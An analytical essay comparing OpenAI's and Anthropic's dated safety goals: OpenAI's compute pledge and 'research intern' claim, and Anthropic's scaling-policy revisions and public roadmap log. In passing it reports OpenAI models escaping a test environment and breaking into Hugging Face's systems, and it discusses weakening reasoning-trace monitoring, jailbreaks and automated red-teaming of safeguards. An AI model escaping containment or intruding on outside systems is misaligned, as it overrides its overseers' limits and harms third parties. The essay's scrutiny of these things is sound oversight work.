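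On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published two long posts about alignment and automated research without mentioning July 2027 or the 20%. In one of them its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He thinks OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than an earlier one, but he also reports that one of the company's main safety tools, reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI still has seven months to convince the research community that it has solved the problem, but judging by Pachocki's account, it is very unlikely to succeed.

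OpenAI now uses computing power for safety in ways that outsiders can partly see. In July 2026 some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced monitoring, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. The similarity to the 20% in the 2023 pledge is a coincidence, because this computing power is used to monitor the riskiest work, not for research on aligning smarter systems.

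### The research intern

OpenAI announced its next dated goal on a livestream in October 2025. The Information reported that Pachocki expected AI to do research "on the level of a research intern" by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman said that the company "may totally fail" and that it aimed to run these systems on hundreds of thousands of chips.

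The definition became clearer over the next year. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous" intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. In September, OpenAI declared the goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026), defining the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The task length was the same, but OpenAI now stressed human direction and did not mention the hundreds of thousands of chips.

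OpenAI's best-known evidence is that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. Before June 2026, agents had run for fewer hours than the staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that it also had more computing power.

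The statistic counts eight hours of running time as one workday. An agent that runs around the clock therefore logs three workdays a day, and a department with one such agent per researcher would score 3 even if the agents finished nothing. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that the number can easily sound like three extra researchers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in Fortune, described it as three days of research output, but the number measures only how long the agents ran.

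Success rates are better evidence because they show whether the agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) states that in November the company reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

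These figures are compatible with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction but does not say how often the system must succeed or how much help it may get. OpenAI would have met the target if it had required agents to complete 40% of half-day tasks alone, but not if it had required 90%.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment, and that nobody outside the company can check the measurements. The article treats the numbers as probably accurate but doubts that they show faster science. OpenAI concedes some of this, calling its measurements preliminary and saying it expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in agent use suggests.

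### Why the two goals ended differently

An obvious explanation is commercial value. Research agents help almost every team at OpenAI, and Pachocki regards automated research as the only way to stay at the frontier. The alignment team wanted chips that other teams could use for products, and the benefit of its work might come years later. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

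Conflict within OpenAI's leadership also played a part. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members fired Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with computing power grew worse after this. Another said the problems had existed from the start, in which case the dispute worsened them but did not cause them.

OpenAI has sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, computing for experiments with it fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A temporary restriction on one model therefore disrupts OpenAI's work less than it seems to, while a real 20% share for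 alignment research would have taken chips away from other work for years.

Fast progress across the whole field helps to explain why OpenAI could declare its intern goal met. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Extending OpenAI's eleven-month goal in the same proportion gives a date between September 2026 and mid-2028, and OpenAI declared success at the start of that range.

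That speed cannot explain why the alignment team lacked chips, since OpenAI could have given the team chips without any scientific progress. It may have made the outcome target harder to meet, because the systems that researchers have to align are also improving. Pachocki warns that progress on alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

The late definition of "intern" does not explain the outcome by itself. OpenAI also left the 20% undefined, which did not help the team because the managers who refused its requests could also decide what the promise meant. A vague target favours whoever interprets it, and in 2026 OpenAI's leaders wanted the intern to succeed. Because the definition came late, we cannot tell how far OpenAI stretched the word, but it was probably not very far, since human interns also work on well-defined tasks under supervision.

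Commercial value is the best of these explanations because it accounts for both the missing chips and the heavy spending on agents. Still, an intern-level assistant was always a much easier goal than solving alignment, and its deadline was only eleven months away, so the people who set it were still in their jobs when it arrived.

### The next date

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its March 2028 target of an automated AI researcher. Altman said in 2025 that the company would "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Kahn describes a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. OpenAI's September figures suggest this would be a big step, because high-level planning was still a minimal share of its agents' output.

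With 15 months left, OpenAI could publish a test in advance, stating which tasks the system must complete, how often and with how much help. It could also let someone else run it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Testing the automated researcher would be additional work for them.

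Meeting the date could conflict with safety. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, and it promises to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough. The 2023 plan set a date for solving alignment, with the automated researcher as a tool for doing so. The September 2026 posts still present the researcher as a way to work on alignment, but they set a date only for the researcher itself.

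## Anthropic's safety policy and its dated safety goals

OpenAI set a date for building an AI research intern, defined the intern loosely and then declared the goal met. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, also judges for itself whether it has met its goals, but it records changes to them in a public log. It introduced its dated safety goals in February 2026, when it withdrew a stronger promise to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

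### A deadline that depended on the model

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic (2026), the first version, from 2023, consisted of "if-then" commitments, which required the company to have a certain set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. For instance, a model that could help people create dangerous weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of its weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet say what much more capable models would need.

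The policy also covered the possibility that the safeguards would not be ready. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay the release of new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

In 2023 nobody knew when AI models would be able to help build weapons, so a calendar date would have been a guess. Anthropic instead tied the deadline to what its models could do, which meant faster progress would bring it forward. The weak point was that Anthropic ran the tests for whether a model had reached a threshold, and a positive result could cost the company a great deal.

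### Early lapses

The policy's one ordinary deadline required the company to test models for dangerous abilities every three months. In October 2024, in a review of the policy's first year, the company disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) says in the policy's version history that it did so because the short interval led to rushed tests and the extra days had improved the latest ones. That is plausible, but the three-month extension was much longer than the overrun.

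It disclosed three other shortfalls:

- Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it try several times and counting the best answer.
- The tests in one area were not designed to show a required safety margin, under which a model had to be well short of a threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold.
- The company had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy.

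Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It loosened two of the rules it had failed to follow, those on the interval and the safety margin.

Anthropic made two more changes in 2025, shortly before it first had to apply ASL-3 in May. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Under that promise, the tests for ASL-4 would have been due with the first ASL-3 model. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded theft by the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded theft by all sophisticated insiders and by anyone a state had compromised.

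Anthropic argued that theft by insiders mattered little for the weapons threat that ASL-3 addresses. That threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they are more likely to get through a jailbreak (a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards) than through a stolen copy. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic still changed what counted as compliance just as it had to comply, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the earlier standard.

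### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, compares it with the previous versions. Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. It kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do, but it turned several of its future safeguards into "industry-wide recommendations". One of these is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had previously presented this as something it would do by itself once its models were capable enough.

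Version 3.0 still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets them out:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
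| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match their safety level, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case of a strong competitor with weak safeguards, in which Anthropic has not promised to delay. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz calls this the most likely situation.

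The promises also depend on the meaning of "highly capable". In February this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and admits in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same. For example, if AI doubled the pace of progress while a shortage of chips halved it, progress would look normal and the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. But if the shortage ended, the pace of progress would double at once, and the safeguards meant for it might not be ready.

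### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main reason was that its competitors had made no equivalent promise. It argued that if it stopped and they didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

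The thresholds were also much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it thought its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act.

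A single company may be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND says that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that governments would be ready to cooperate by the time it needed such protection. It could have kept the pledge by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

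Anthropic thinks the old policy partly worked. It credits ASL-3 with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. The classifiers are better evidence than those policies that a public promise can make a company do something it otherwise would not, because Anthropic had to build them to comply. However, we have only the company's word that it would not have built them anyway.

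### The defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He thinks specific promises about the future were a mistake, because a company knows too little to choose them well and may regret them later.

Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Anthropic might have had to pause if it announced that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a reason to find that the model had not. The new Risk Reports assess the company's models every three to six months, and no finding in them automatically blocks a release, which Karnofsky considers an advantage.

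This is the strongest part of the defence, and it also fits other cases, such as the English ambulance services that "corrected" their response times when managers' jobs depended on them. But another remedy, besides removing the consequence, is to let someone else do the measuring. Version 3.0 itself states that independent bodies would ideally judge whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough.

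Mowshowitz accepts that a pause made only to honour an old promise would be pointless, and he credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. But he objects that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, as saying that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that the 2023 text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the new policy does, and called this poor judgement.

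Version 3.0 changed the substance of Anthropic's promise, and readers of the 2023 text had good reason to expect a pause. Anthropic's defenders correctly point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that earlier versions had an escape clause. But in 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended it to cover a rival that crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Even then, strict safeguards were the default, and Anthropic needed a reason to lower them. Version 3.0 made weaker safeguards the default.

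Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option because they had never thought a pause likely and would rather have an honest policy than one the company would not follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

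The Future of Life Institute was more critical. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its 2026 index, but only a C+, and recommended that the company reverse its retreat on pausing. The institute's reviewers wrote that the "moving goalpost" on pause pledges had weakened safety frameworks everywhere.

### A pause without a pledge

In November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

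The pause covers general release, which is much less than the 2023 pledge to stop training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants laws that would slow it. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This is another if-then promise, but it has no threshold.

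Mowshowitz said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a real sacrifice. It is too early to say whether this pause will qualify, but it weakens the claim that a company will never hold back without a binding promise. However, Anthropic chose when to begin the pause and can choose when to end it, so competitors cannot plan around it.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

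Version 3.0 replaced part of the old structure with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates. The policy calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and states that they are not hard commitments. The company promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. Anthropic (2026) hopes that the public dates will push departments with other priorities to cooperate, as many of the goals require.

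Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives completed and altered goals with their original wording and dates. The table combines this archive with the roadmap's log up to 19 October 2026.

| Goal | First date | Changed date | Result reported by 19 October 2026 | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | | Two started, logged on 2 April | Met |
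| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal | Met |
| Secure research environment, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security | Postponed, then mostly met |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | | Declared fulfilled on 8 July | Met, possibly a few days late |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | | Built | Met |
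| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | | Partly completed, then retired on 19 October | Partly missed and admitted |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Met early |
| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | | Added on 19 October | Still due |
| Automated investigation of misuse | 1 January 2027 | | | Still due |
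| Monitoring of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | | | Still due |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | | Added on 19 October | Still due |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | | Two areas added on 19 October | Still due |

By its own account, Anthropic met five of the seven goals it has closed. Most of the seven were for outputs that a company can produce with its own staff, such as a report, a prototype or a set of proposals.

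The data retention goal was one of the easiest. Some customers can require Anthropic to keep none of their data, which protects their privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. The company promised an internal report on this problem and then, within six weeks, either a new goal or an announcement that there would be none. It announced that there would be none. It said it was working on a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, but that a public date would not help because internal processes would provide enough pressure. This argument is odd because Anthropic set up the roadmap on the grounds that public dates provide useful pressure. Anthropic can also meet the goal due on 15 January in either of two ways, by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to.

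### The security project

The security project is the only one whose deadline changed. Anthropic wanted to find out what its work would look like under extreme protection, with isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and strong physical security. Phase 1 was a list of what this would require and a first estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the 15 May deadline, the company postponed it to 30 September so that the staff could work on its broader security goal. It also said that isolated networks now looked unlikely to be feasible within one or two years.

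In October Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and had also built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. It had skipped work on matching physical controls "in favor of other work". It now planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that it changed its mind because of the research.

Phase 1 required only an inventory and an estimate, so the company could have called the goal met without mentioning the physical part. It disclosed the gap anyway, which counts in favour of its log.

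### The red-teaming goal

The red-teaming goal had the clearest test. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. It aimed to build an internal method at least as good as all of these participants combined, and said in February that it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. By October it had an automated system, which it compared with the best human entries on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

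This is an impressive result, and it came almost three months early. But the goal covered safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, and the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic decided the result was enough and removed the goal. It plans to publish more details, which would let outsiders check the comparison.

### The Constitution goal

The Constitution is a public document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. The company set itself several tasks for 1 October:

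- keep the public text in step with the one it uses in training
- check a sample of training data against it
- assess every major model's behaviour, using interpretability (methods for examining a model's inner workings)
- thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are safe, for example on models deliberately trained to misbehave

Anthropic reported that it had kept the text up to date and that interpretability now featured in all recent assessments. It had tested its safety arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It stopped the routine checks of training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Eighteen days after the deadline, it retired the whole goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment.

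Anthropic had been moderately confident about the interpretability work and highly confident about the rest of the assessments. It delivered the interpretability work but fell short on the testing, which suggests that companies cannot reliably predict which of their safety goals will be hard.

In July the company had also changed its promise to update the public Constitution. The deadline moved from within 90 days of "relevant internal updates" to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 July, the public update would be due on 30 May on a plain reading of the first version, and on 29 September under the second. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been, but the change could also make an update that was late under the first version count as on time.

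### What a public log adds

Without the log, a reader in December 2026 would find a roadmap with five goals, all due in the future, and might conclude that the company had never missed a goal. The log records the abandoned Constitution goal, the postponed security project and the reasons given for each. It also lists a correction to one deadline, which Anthropic had misprinted as 15 September instead of 30 September.

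This makes it hard to abandon a goal quietly. Jiang and colleagues had to search years of separate reports to find which emissions targets had disappeared, but anyone can reconstruct Anthropic's record in an hour. Anthropic must also discuss missed goals and roadmap changes in its Risk Reports, the latest of which is the August *Risk Report* (2026).

A log also lets critics hold Anthropic to its own rule against weakening goals that it cannot carry out. The company attributed the security project's setback to different priorities and the Constitution's to a rethink of its alignment goals, rather than to failure. These may be the real reasons, but almost any delay can be described as a change of priorities, so the rule prohibits very little.

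### What self-grading leaves unchecked

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". The company withholds parts of the public roadmap to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. The complete version is available to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, which is a real check, but their careers and, often, their shares in the company may discourage them from doing so.

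Outside checks are limited. The third-party check on Anthropic's procedures happens about once a year and does not assess the quality of the results. A full outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted, and people inside the company or its Trust decide whether it is. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, which strengthens this check if the Trust uses it. These rules were still in force in early December, when Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

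Self-grading matters more here than it would for a standalone list of goals, because the policy relies on the roadmap. Version 3.4 names five things Anthropic will do by the time AI can automate its research, and four of them are roadmap goals: the security projects, the monitoring of AI development, the alignment assessments and the red-teaming. Anthropic thinks this level of automation is plausible as soon as early 2027. The broad security improvements, the largest goal, are not due until July. The alignment assessments no longer have a date, although the policy still promises them.

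The 2023 policy would have required a pause if AI reached that level before the safeguards were ready. The current policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are all behaving safely. Otherwise, Anthropic will report the missed goal in its log and decide for itself what to do.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who get access similar to an employee's. They could check whether the company has completed a goal if it lets them examine the unredacted roadmap and publish what they find. Williams and Freund suggest a simpler step, that Anthropic commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to each goal. It would be hard to blame bad luck for missing an input target like this.
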